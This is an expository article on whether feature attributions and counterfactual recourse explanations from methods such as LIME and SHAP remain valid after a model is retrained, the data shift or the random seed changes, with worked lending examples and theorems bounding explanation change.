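# Model-agnostic explanations after a model update: the effects of retraining, data shift and random seeds

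## Black-box explanation methods, model updates and what validity means

A model-agnostic explanation method explains the output of a machine-learning model using only the model's inputs and outputs. The user feeds the model chosen inputs, records the outputs and summarises the pattern. The same tool therefore works on a decision tree, a neural network or a vendor's product whose code and parameters the buyer cannot inspect. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Permutation importance scores each feature over a whole dataset. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would receive the desired prediction. When an organisation gives one to a person as advice on how to obtain a better decision,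 researchers call it recourse.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that lenders routinely retrain their credit-scoring models when the economy or borrowers' habits change. A model update is any replacement of the model in use with another, for any reason. An applicant can receive an explanation from one model in March and reapply to a different one in September. How much of the March explanation still holds depends on what changed in between and on what the applicant took the explanation to mean.

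### How the methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the queried model's behaviour near the input. For a text classifier, LIME makes many copies of the document, removes a random selection of words from each, and queries the model on every copy. It weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\sigma$ is a width set by the user, so closer copies count more. It then selects at most $K$ words with lasso regression, a form of linear regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and fits their weights by least squares. These word weights are the explanation. The paper's standard for an explanation is local fidelity, meaning that the simple model has to match the queried model near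 the input.

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff fairly among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. With $F$ the set of all features, the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

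where $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In words: take every possible group of the other features, see how far the output moves when feature $i$ joins the group, and average those movements so that every order of joining counts equally. The attributions add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps from background data, a sample of other cases. The program keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$, takes the remaining values from a background row, queries the model, and averages the outputs over the rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a different background distribution defines a different $v$, and so a different correct answer. Exact calculation needs $2^{d-1}$ groups per feature when there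 are $d$ features, so practical versions work from samples, and rerunning them on the same model and input can give a different result (explainer noise). A linear model with weights $w_j$ and independent features needs no sampling, because Lundberg and Lee's formula simplifies to $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average.

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman proposed for random forests in 2001, is simpler. It measures the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column so that it carries no information about the outcome, and measures the error again without retraining the model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls the ratio of the second error to the first "model reliance". A value of 1 means that shuffling the feature leaves the error unchanged, and a value of 2 means that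 the error doubles. When features depend on one another, shuffling also creates rows that hardly occur in reality, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the scores can then be highly misleading.

Counterfactual search looks for the nearest input with a different outcome. The standard illustration comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Their procedure solves

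$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ is a distance and $w$ stands for the model's weights, which the search holds fixed. In practice the program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Their preferred distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and adds up the results, which favours answers that alter only one or two features. For a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades, one such answer left a weak student's earlier grades alone and raised the entrance-exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

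In all of these procedures, $f$ is the model that the user queried. A model-agnostic method can run on any model, but its output for one model may not hold for another. Ribeiro and his co-authors count it as an advantage that such a method can explain future classifiers, but it has to be run again to do so. The explanation already in a customer's file does not carry over. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) makes the same observation about counterfactuals. The usual method finds the smallest change that flips the prediction of one fixed model, although several different classifiers often solve the same problem almost equally well.

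### One applicant, two models

In an invented example, a lender records income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99, so they are nearly equal for everyone. Model A gives each applicant the score $2x_1$, model B gives $2x_2$, and a score above 0 means approval. The models give different decisions for about 4.5 percent of applicants, or about 1.4 percent if the correlation is 0.999.

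An applicant at $(-1, -1)$ is below average in both income and savings. Both models score this applicant −2 and reject the application. The linear formula for SHAP attributes all of A's score to income and all of B's to savings.

| | Model A (score $2x_1$) | Model B (score $2x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at (−1, −1) | −2, rejected | −2, rejected |
| SHAP attributions (income, savings) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
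| Score after raising income to 0.1 | 0.2, approved | −2, rejected |
| Permutation importance (income, savings) | (9, 1) | (1, 8.3) |
| SHAP, absent features inferred from known ones | (−1.01, −0.99) | (−0.99, −1.01) |

Sampling noise plays no part here, and each explanation is exactly right about its own model. Yet somebody who follows the advice "raise income to 0.1" succeeds if A is still in place and gains nothing if B has replaced it. If the lender gives the same advice to everyone whom A rejects, the switch to B defeats it in about 95.5 percent of cases. (The permutation scores assume that the true outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and that squared error measures the loss.)

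Real applicants sit close to the line on which income equals savings, and there the two models must agree because both fit the data. The advice leads to the point $(0.1, -1)$, which is far from that line, in a region with so few applicants that the data barely constrain a model's predictions. A search for the smallest change ends up there because moving one feature is a smaller change than moving both. Raising both features to 0.1 would win approval under either model, but it requires twice the total change. Pawelczyk et al. found the same trade-off on real data, where counterfactuals that stay near actual cases survive a change of model more often but require larger changes.

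The attributions in the last row of the table hold steady only because they do not describe the particular model. SHAP can fill in absent features in two ways. The interventional version draws them without regard to the features already known, which gives $(-2, 0)$ for model A. The observational version, shown in the last row, infers them from the known features. For example, if savings are at −1, it infers that income is probably close to −1 too. This splits the credit almost evenly between the two features, so the explanation barely changes when B replaces A. But it also assigns about half of A's decision to savings, which A does not use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) rejects the observational version for this reason and gives a causal argument for the interventional one.

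Are pairs like A and B rare? Statisticians have a name for the set they belong to. Given a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a small margin $\epsilon$, Fisher and his co-authors define the Rashomon set as every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : E[L(f,Z)] \le E[L(f_{\text{ref}},Z)] + \epsilon\}$$

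Here $L$ is the loss and $Z$ is a randomly drawn case. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher's group propose reporting the lowest and highest importance that a feature has across all models in the set, instead of its importance in one model. In the lender's case, the range for income would span at least 1 to 9.

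On real data, models with similar accuracy can disagree on many predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports a search among linear classifiers trained on criminal records, restricted to those within one percentage point of the best model's error. A single competing model reversed the prediction for 17 percent of individuals. For 44 percent, at least one competing model would have reversed it, and an analyst could have produced conflicting explanations for everyone in this second group. Because the search deliberately looked for disagreement, these figures show how many predictions an update could change without a visible loss of accuracy, and ordinary retraining may well change fewer.

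### Kinds of model update

The mildest update is a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The data and settings stay the same, but a neural network starts from different initial weights and ends with different final ones. A larger update is retraining on a new sample from the same population. The smallest version of this is removing a single record. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) studies single-record removal and new seeds because both seem inconsequential and happen in practice.

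Data shift, by contrast, is a change in the distribution of the data between periods or places. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied a natural shift by training one model on World Health Organization life-expectancy data from before 2012 and another on data from all years. For other datasets, they simulated a shift by adding random noise to the training data. Finally, the developer may change the architecture or settings, for instance by moving from decision trees to a neural network or by penalising large weights more heavily.

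A scheduled retraining usually combines several changes. The data are newer, the seed is different, and someone may have tuned the settings again. To learn which change disrupts the explanations, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others fixed. Meyer's group gave the old and new networks the same initial weights for this reason, knowing from earlier work that a new seed alone disturbs attributions. They also distinguish between retraining from scratch and fine-tuning, in which training resumes from the old model's weights.

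Data can also shift while the model stays the same. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) separates the effects of data drift from those of model changes. It trains one Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector made of random trees, on the first period only and runs it unchanged on every later window. It then trains four more forests with the same settings, each on one of the later windows. The unchanged forest shows how drift affects the explanations of a fixed model, and comparing it with the other four shows what adaptation adds.

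Explanations can change even when the model does not. Suppose that average income in the lender's population rises by 0.5 and the lender refreshes its background data. Model A's attribution to income for the applicant with income −1 then goes from −2 to $2(-1 - 0.5) = -3$, although the model, the applicant and the score have not changed.

### Three senses of validity

Much of the argument over whether explanations "survive" an update comes from the different meanings of "valid". A valid explanation may be a true account of the model that made the decision, advice that still works under the next model, or a correct claim about the world, for instance that low savings are associated with loan default.

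Wachter and her co-authors say an explanation can help someone understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change for a better result. The first two purposes concern a past decision, so they require only a true account of the model that made it, and a later update cannot make that account false. But an explanation computed after an update may describe the wrong model. If model A rejected someone in March and the lender computes the explanation from model B in September, the lender will tell the applicant that savings were the problem, even though they had no influence on the decision. Wachter's group therefore insist on using the model in force at the time of the decision, which means either computing the counterfactual then or archiving a copy of the model.

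Advice on how to get a better decision next time depends on a model that may not exist yet. Meyer's group describe an applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a rejection and works to earn more. Meanwhile, an update makes the credit score the main factor, and the rise in pay no longer helps much. Wachter and her co-authors limit the use of counterfactuals as advice to models and environments that vary little over time, or to models "artificially frozen" for the individual. They suggest that a lender could also agree by contract to honour its advice for a set period. Barocas and his co-authors list a stable model among the assumptions that advocates of such explanations tend to make without noticing.

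Claims about the world must meet a different standard from claims about a model. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) separate "model audit", which examines a model for its own sake, from "scientific inference", which uses the model to learn about a phenomenon. They say that research on explanation methods often conflates the two. Scientists already use these methods to infer which features predict crop yields or personality traits, and readers easily mistake a description of one fitted model for a finding about crops or people.

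The two purposes can even call for different versions of the same method, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues showed with two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). In the first, they trained a model of loan default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then set each applicant's features to the population average one at a time, in the order that SHAP ranked them. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the observational one, because the interventional ranking identified the features that the model used. In the second, they took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes. It spread credit over correlated genes, whereas the fitted model used only a few from each correlated group.

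Another way to support claims about the world is to explain many models instead of one. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes the explanation of one fixed model from the average explanation over all the models that a learning process would produce. Error bars that cover only the fixed model are too narrow for conclusions about the process behind the data. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) offers both kinds of explanation. It can score a trained model, or it can take an untrained learning algorithm and a resampling plan, train a new model in every round and average the scores. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) measures a feature's importance across all the good models in the Rashomon set. Averaging A and B gives $(-1, -1)$, which is about as much as the lender's data can support, because low income and low savings go together and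 we cannot tell from the data which of them matters.

A serious objection to testing explanations against updates is that an explanation describes the model it came from, so it should change when the model changes, and this shouldn't count as a failure. Lundberg and Lee build this requirement into SHAP as a property they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, the feature's attribution must not fall. Ribeiro and his co-authors show why sensitivity to the model is useful. Their classifier, which distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, was right on 94 percent of held-out cases, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. A method that gave every classifier the same explanation could not have revealed this.

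The objection is correct for accounts of past decisions. Model B's arrival doesn't make model A's explanation wrong, and the lender's only duty is to keep good records. The objection fails for advice, because the applicant will face the new model, and advice that was accurate for the withdrawn model may no longer apply. For claims about the world, the answer depends on what caused the change. If the world has shifted, a new explanation may reflect a real difference. But if the explanation reverses after a new seed, with the same data and the same accuracy, then the original claim depended on chance in training.

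The objection should still affect how people run the tests. An explanation that never changed would also be wrong. A program that printed "income first, savings second" for every model would pass any stability test without describing any of the models. If the lender removes income from its model, the attribution to income should drop to zero, and a method that doesn't show this is defective. So a change in explanations means little until someone has compared it with the change in the model's behaviour and checked that the new explanation is true of the new model. The switch from A to B is worrying because the attributions change completely while 95.5 percent of decisions stay the same.

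### Measuring the effect of an update

This field relies mainly on three measures. Prediction disagreement is the share of test cases that two models classify differently. The invalidation rate is the share of counterfactual explanations that no longer receive the desired prediction after an update. Top-k agreement is the overlap between the $k$ most important features in two explanations.

Suppose that a lender runs its old and new models on 1,000 past applications and they differ on 30. Prediction disagreement is 3 percent. The old model had rejected 400 of the applicants, and each of them received a counterfactual. The lender feeds those 400 altered applications to the new model, which rejects 100 of them, so the invalidation rate is 25 percent. The two rates can lie far apart because disagreement concerns real cases, while invalidation concerns invented ones that the search has placed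 just across the old decision boundary. Black's group give the formal version for a single counterfactual $x_c$ found on a model with parameters $\theta$:

$$IV(x_c, \Theta) = E_{\theta' \sim \Theta}\,\mathbb{1}[F(x_c; \theta') \ne F(x_c; \theta)]$$

This rate is the probability that a model drawn from the distribution $\Theta$ of possible updates classifies $x_c$ differently. It depends on the kind of update, so a rate measured across new random seeds cannot be used as the rate under data shift. Averages can also hide large differences between groups. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* reports that, in one of its criminal-record datasets, models that performed almost equally well gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 percent of African-Americans and 37.2 percent of white people.

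To illustrate top-k agreement, Meyer's group use a model with four features whose attributions are $(-0.1, -0.4, 0.2, 0.3)$. Features are ranked by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, so the top two are features 2 and 4. If an update changes the attributions to $(-0.3, -0.35, 0.1, 0.2)$, the top two become features 2 and 1. One of the two features is shared, so top-2 agreement is 0.5. Hwang's group instead report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. In this example it is $1 - 1/3$, or about 0.67. Meyer's group also use stricter scores that require the signs to match, because a feature can stay in the top k while switching from helping an applicant to hurting them.

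Some studies instead measure the distance between the two lists of attributions. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score from the average change in attributions between successive versions of a model, with values near 1 for stable explanations. Such distances can miss a change in the leading feature. Attributions of $(0.30, 0.29, 0.01)$ and $(0.29, 0.30, 0.01)$ are only 0.014 apart, but their leading features differ, so a person given a single reason for a rejection would get a different one. Hwang's group found this pattern in real SHAP output.

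Agreement scores also need a chance baseline. Two lists of $k$ features picked at random out of $d$ overlap by $k/d$ on average. Meyer's group use six features from the Adult income data, so random top-5 lists would agree at 0.83. Their HELOC data on home-equity loans have 23 features, which lowers chance agreement to 0.22. A top-5 agreement of 0.8 would therefore be no better than chance on Adult but well above it on HELOC.

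## Mathematical results on how far an explanation can move

Invalidation rates and top-k agreement measure how an update has already affected a set of explanations. Several theorems give limits on how far explanations can move before the update happens. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the model, the data or the search for counterfactuals, and those assumptions determine which updates it covers.

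### From shifted data to shifted gradients

Meyer and colleagues study how far explanations move when a developer fine-tunes a trained neural network on slightly different data. They analyse gradient explanations, which list how fast the output changes as each input feature increases. They first bound how far the network's parameters can move, then use that to bound how far the gradient can move.

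To measure the shift, they pair each old record with a new one in the way that keeps the distances between partners as small as possible. These distances make up $d(D_1, D_2)$. (The paper's formula adds them up while its text speaks of an average, but the ratios below are the same either way.) If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the old and new parameters, then

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

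Here $L$ is the old model's Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast its output can change as the input changes. With $L = 3$, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. Weight decay has strength $\gamma$, so training minimises the usual loss plus $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$, which penalises large weights. $C$ is a constant that the authors expect to be small.

In the proof, the old parameters fit the old data well, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much worse they can fit the new data. With weight decay, moving away from the new optimum raises the loss on the new data by at least $\gamma$ times the squared distance. Since the old parameters still fit the new data fairly well, they can't be far from that optimum.

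If $L = 1$, $d = 0.04$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the square root is 2. Quadrupling the shift to $d = 0.16$ doubles the square root to 4. Keeping the shift at 0.04 but using ten times as much weight decay reduces it to 0.63. Actual movements can be much smaller than the limit. Without weight decay the limit is infinite, but in one of the paper's fine-tuning experiments the parameters moved by only 1.69.

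The theorem assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and that training on a given dataset always finds the same unique minimum. Neural networks violate the second assumption, since renumbering the hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function. If the data stay the same, $d$ is 0 and the limit shrinks to $C$, but a network trained from a new seed can still end up with very different weights. The theorem suits fine-tuning better because training resumes from the old weights. The distance $d$ also compares only inputs, so it is still 0 if next year's applicants look just like this year's but default more often, which is the change that matters most to a lender.

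The second part of the argument turns parameter movement into gradient movement:

$$E_x\,\|\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)\|_2 \;\le\; L_{\Theta,D}\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|_2$$

The factor $L_{\Theta,D}$ is the gradient's average sensitivity to the parameters along the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues show that $L_{\Theta,D}$ is at most the average of $\|\theta\|_2 + \beta\,\phi(\theta)$ along that line. The constant $\beta$ is the greatest curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each hidden unit. The path norm $\phi$ is calculated by multiplying the weights along each route from an input to the output, squaring these products, adding them up and taking the square root.

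Suppose the weights have norm 2 and path norm 0.5, and $\beta = 5$. The factor is at most 4.5, so a parameter movement of 2 allows an average gradient movement of 9. A smoother activation function with $\beta = 2$ lowers this limit to 6. The limit doesn't apply to ReLU, a very common activation function, because its sharp corner amounts to infinite curvature. Weight decay helps by keeping the parameters closer together and making them smaller.

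The limit applies to the average movement over inputs, so an average of 0.1 could mean that the gradient moves by 1 for one applicant in ten and not at all for the other nine. The authors present their conditions as sufficient but not necessary. They use them to predict which training choices help, but not how large the changes will be.

### From gradients to LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query the model at points away from the input, where the slope at the input may be a poor guide. A limit on gradients therefore doesn't apply to them directly. For LIME there is a partial bridge. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a simplified version alongside SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. If both draw their copies $a$ from the same normal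 distribution, centred on the input $x$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$E[\nabla f(a)] \;=\; \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

The left side is SmoothGrad's expected explanation, and the right side gives the slopes of the linear model that LIME would fit to unlimited samples. For example, with a single feature, $f(a) = a^2$ and $x = 1$, the gradient $2a$ averages 2, and the fitted line also has a slope of 2.

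SmoothGrad averages gradients near $x$, so if the old and new models have similar gradients throughout that neighbourhood, the simplified LIME will also give similar explanations. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the change in the explanation after an update is the explanation of the difference $f_2 - f_1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the slopes therefore move by at most $s/\sigma$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap between the two models' outputs over the sampled copies and $\sigma$ is the sampling width. With $s = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, they move by at most 0.1. Calculating this limit requires no knowledge of the models' parameters.

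Unlike the simplified version, the standard LIME program sorts numerical features into bins, weights the copies by distance and keeps only a few features. When two features have nearly tied slopes, a small change in the slopes can therefore replace one with the other in the list that an applicant receives. The equivalence also needs a differentiable model. A decision tree has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but a line fitted to its outputs can have a clear slope. Finally, the result concerns averages over unlimited samples. In the sample-size theorem, halving the error takes four times as many queries.

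For SHAP there is a more direct result. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, start from the largest gap between the two models' outputs. Call it $\delta$. Each value $v(S)$ in the SHAP formula is an average of outputs, so it moves by at most $\delta$, and the difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ moves by at most $2\delta$. An attribution is a weighted average of such differences, so it too moves by at most $2\delta$. For all $d$ features together,

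$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\;\delta$$

With 20 features and a largest gap of 0.01 in predicted probability, no single attribution moves by more than 0.02, and the whole list moves by at most 0.089. The update also can't reverse the order of two features whose attributions differ by more than $4\delta$, here 0.04.

Observational SHAP infers absent features from the known ones, so two models have similar attributions if they nearly agree on realistic inputs. With interventional SHAP, similar attributions are guaranteed only if the models nearly agree on unrealistic inputs too, because the method also evaluates combinations of features that no applicant has. Suppose that two models differ by at most 0.01 on realistic applicants but by as much as 1 elsewhere, and that 30 percent of the filled-in rows are unrealistic. Each $v(S)$ can then move by up to $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3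 \times 1 = 0.307$, and an attribution by up to about 0.61. This is how the lender's models A and B could give almost everyone the same decision and still produce opposite attributions.

Observational SHAP can credit features that the model doesn't use. Lin and colleagues show that its guarantee of robustness to small changes in the applicant's own data is also weaker when features depend on one another.

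Their theorem applies whether the update came from a new seed, new data or a new architecture. But a developer can't determine $\delta$ from the usual statistics, because two models with equal accuracy can still differ greatly on some inputs, and prediction disagreement measures how often the models differ, not by how much. The theorem also assumes exact attributions and fixed background data, so explainer noise and refreshed background data can move an explanation further. The authors call their limits conservative.

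### Counterfactuals and a moving boundary

A counterfactual either receives the desired prediction from the new model or doesn't, whereas attributions can change gradually. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) split the distance from an applicant to a counterfactual into $q$, the part up to the decision boundary, and $l$, the part beyond it. They conclude that, of two counterfactuals for the same applicant, the closer one is at least as likely to fail after an update. Standard search methods look for the closest counterfactual, so they favour fragile ones.

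The proof assumes that the boundary's movement averages out to zero and that $q$ has the same expected value for both counterfactuals. Any extra cost must then come from a larger overshoot, which leaves more room for the boundary to move. This reasoning holds when both counterfactuals lie in the same direction from the applicant, but it can fail when they change different features. For example, if raising income by 1 clears the boundary comfortably and raising savings by 2 barely clears it, the income change has the lower cost and also leaves more room for the boundary to move.

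Rawal and colleagues also derive an exact probability for a simple case. Both models are linear, and their boundaries are parallel and a distance $\delta$ apart. (This $\delta$ is a distance between boundaries, not a gap in outputs.) For continuous features, the probability of invalidation is

$$1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$$

where $1/\rho$ is the average overshoot. With $\rho = 2$, counterfactuals land 0.5 past the boundary on average. A boundary move of 0.1 then invalidates 18 percent of them, and a move of 0.5 invalidates 63 percent. These figures assume that the new model is stricter. A more lenient boundary invalidates none, so if both directions are equally likely the expected rates are about 9 and 32 percent.

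The formula depends on the overshoot, which is how far past the boundary the search stops. The authors argue that each step depends only on the one before, and infer that the overshoot follows an exponential distribution. The inference also requires the search to have the same chance of ending at every step, which they assume. Under that assumption, a search that is already 0.5 past the boundary will go another 0.5 on average, the same as a search that has just crossed it. But the paper defines the goal of the search as the nearest point with the desired prediction. A search that achieves this stops at the boundary, or at a small margin that the programmer has set.

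Other stopping rules give very different results for the same boundary moves:

| Overshoot past the old boundary | Invalidated by a move of 0.1 | Invalidated by a move of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average 0.5 | 18% | 63% |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Always 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Always 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the invalidation rate is the share of counterfactuals whose overshoot is smaller than the boundary's movement. This relationship doesn't depend on the exponential distribution, so a lender could apply it by measuring the overshoots from its own search. When the overshoots are nearly identical, either all of the counterfactuals become invalid or none do. The authors' experiments include several rates of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which fit this pattern but could have other causes.

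They also argue that the linear result is a lower bound for nonlinear models, but this argument is shaky because their formula can give probabilities above 100 percent. It divides the linear probability by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle at which a piece of the boundary is tilted. At 60 degrees and a boundary move of 0.5, this turns 63 percent into 126 percent.

### Models with several boundaries

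Black and colleagues show that in a deep network, moving a point away from one decision boundary can bring it closer to another. A linear model has only one boundary, so moving straight away from it always makes the point safer. They consider a network with one layer of ReLU units and two boundaries, $H_1$ and $H_2$. Under a geometric condition on the starting point, there is always another point that is at least as far from $H_1$ but lies exactly on $H_2$. If no such point exists, the two boundaries are the same. They conclude that distance from the original input is a reliable guide to distance from a boundary only in linear models.

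Suppose a model approves applicants whose value on some feature lies between 0 and 1. An applicant at −0.5 could move to 0.1, a change of 0.6, or to 0.95, a change of 1.45. The point at 0.95 is 0.05 from the nearest boundary, and the point at 0.1 is 0.1 from it. If an update moves both boundaries inwards by 0.07, only the counterfactual at 0.95 fails.

The theorem proves that such points exist, but it doesn't show that searches often find them. The evidence on that question is experimental. In tests by Black and colleagues on six datasets, cost explained between 1 and 17 percent of the variation in invalidation. None of this contradicts the linear result. Black and colleagues accept that a stable counterfactual may have to have a higher cost than the minimum, but they object to using cost alone to choose between counterfactuals.

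They recommend looking for points where the model is confident and its output changes slowly, because both properties increase the guaranteed distance to the nearest boundary. If a counterfactual's score is $m$ above the approval threshold and the model's Lipschitz constant in the surrounding region is $L$, the score can't fall to the threshold within a distance of $m/L$ in any direction. With $m = 0.3$, there is no boundary within 0.1 of the counterfactual if $L = 3$, and none within 0.6 if $L = 0.5$.

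The paper's own theorem on the subject is narrower. It concerns a network whose lower layers stay fixed while the developer retrains the top layer, changing its weights from $w$ to $w'$ by at most $\Delta$. It limits the change in $\chi$, the average gradient over a set of points associated with the input, which the authors use as a stand-in for the position of nearby boundaries:

$$\|\chi(x;w)-\chi(x;w')\| \;\le\; K\left[\,s\,\|w-\lambda w'\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|w\|+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\right)\right]$$

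$K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the lower layers over those points. The factor $s$ is the slope of the sigmoid, which turns the network's score into a probability. This slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only about 0.01 at 0.99, so $s$ shrinks as the network becomes more confident. $\lambda$ is the ratio of the new slope to the old one.

With $K = 4$, $\|w\| = 2$, $\Delta = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 4.8 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.4 at 0.99. Halving $K$ lowers the limit at 0.5 to 2.4. The theorem therefore supports the advice on smoothness far more strongly than the advice on confidence, for which the $m/L$ calculation is the better argument. The limit is also loose, since it stays at 4 when $\Delta = 0$, even though the gradient can't move if the weights don't. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only the top layer and doesn't directly limit invalidation,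 and they rely on experiments to test whether the heuristic works more widely.

### The set of near-optimal models

Fisher and his co-authors call the range of a feature's importance over the Rashomon set its model class reliance. They measure importance by model reliance, the permutation-based ratio of errors, and the range runs from the lowest value that any model in the set gives the feature to the highest. If the old and new models both belong to the set, and the data distribution is unchanged, the feature's importance can't change by more than the width of this range, so a narrow range is reassuring. If the range is wide, an update could change the importance a great deal without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

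The width of a feature's range of importance depends on how much error the analyst tolerates. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) examined loan data released by FICO, a credit-scoring company, using small decision trees. The strongest predictor was the External Risk Estimate, a score that lenders often buy from outside agencies. The best tree had an error of 0.29, and every tree with an error close to that relied on this score. Once the permitted error reached 0.32, the range of importance, allowing for sampling error, included zero, so a tree three percentage points less accurate might not need the score at all.

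A shift in the data can alter the Rashomon set, but Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the set changes gradually when the shift is small. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the shift changes the inputs but not the relation between inputs and outcomes. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If this divergence is at most $\epsilon^2/8$, every model whose loss is within $\epsilon/2$ of the best under the old distribution has a loss within $\epsilon$ of the best under the new one.

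A divergence that small can change any model's expected loss by at most $\epsilon/4$. A given model's loss may rise by that amount while the best competing model's loss falls by the same amount, so the gap between them grows by at most $\epsilon/2$.

The requirement that the divergence be small is strict. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, the divergence can be at most 0.0002, which allows the mean of a single normally distributed feature to move by at most 0.02 standard deviations. If average income rose by half a standard deviation, $\epsilon$ would have to be 1 for the theorem to apply, and every model would then qualify.

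A companion theorem covers changed records when the loss is the share of wrong predictions. If two datasets of $n$ records differ in at most $K$ of them, every model in the Rashomon set for one is also in the set for the other once the analyst raises the latter's tolerance by $2K/n$. If 100 of 10,000 records are replaced, an increase of 0.02 is enough.

Neither theorem limits how far the explanation of the deployed model can move. Training picks one model from the set, usually the one with the lowest loss, and when several are nearly tied, a small change in the data can change which one that is. Suppose model A makes 2,000 errors on 10,000 records and model B makes 2,005. The developer replaces three records that A classified correctly and B didn't with three on which the reverse is true. A now makes 2,003 errors and B makes 2,002, so training picks B. The companion theorem raises the tolerance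 by only 0.0006, and both models were in the set before and after the replacement. But if A relies on income and B on savings, the applicant's explanation has changed completely.

The same theorem also supports a remedy, which is to keep the old model, A, along with all its explanations. After this update, A's error is at most 0.06 percentage points above that of the new best model, so the developer could keep it and lose almost no accuracy. Hsu and colleagues similarly note that after a small shift, a developer can look for a good model within the existing set instead of starting again.

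Weight decay can also break near-ties in loss between models. If the ordinary loss is convex, as in logistic regression, adding the penalty $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ ensures that every model whose penalised loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum has parameters within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon/\gamma}$ of the best model's. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces this distance from 1 to 0.32. In the lender's case, the penalty is smaller for the score $x_1 + x_2$ than for $2x_1$ or $2x_2$, because its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. Retraining on similar data would then keep giving income and savings similar weights. A neural network's loss isn't convex and can have many separate minima of similar depth even with weight decay, so the random seed can determine which one training reaches.

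## Experiments that change only the random seed

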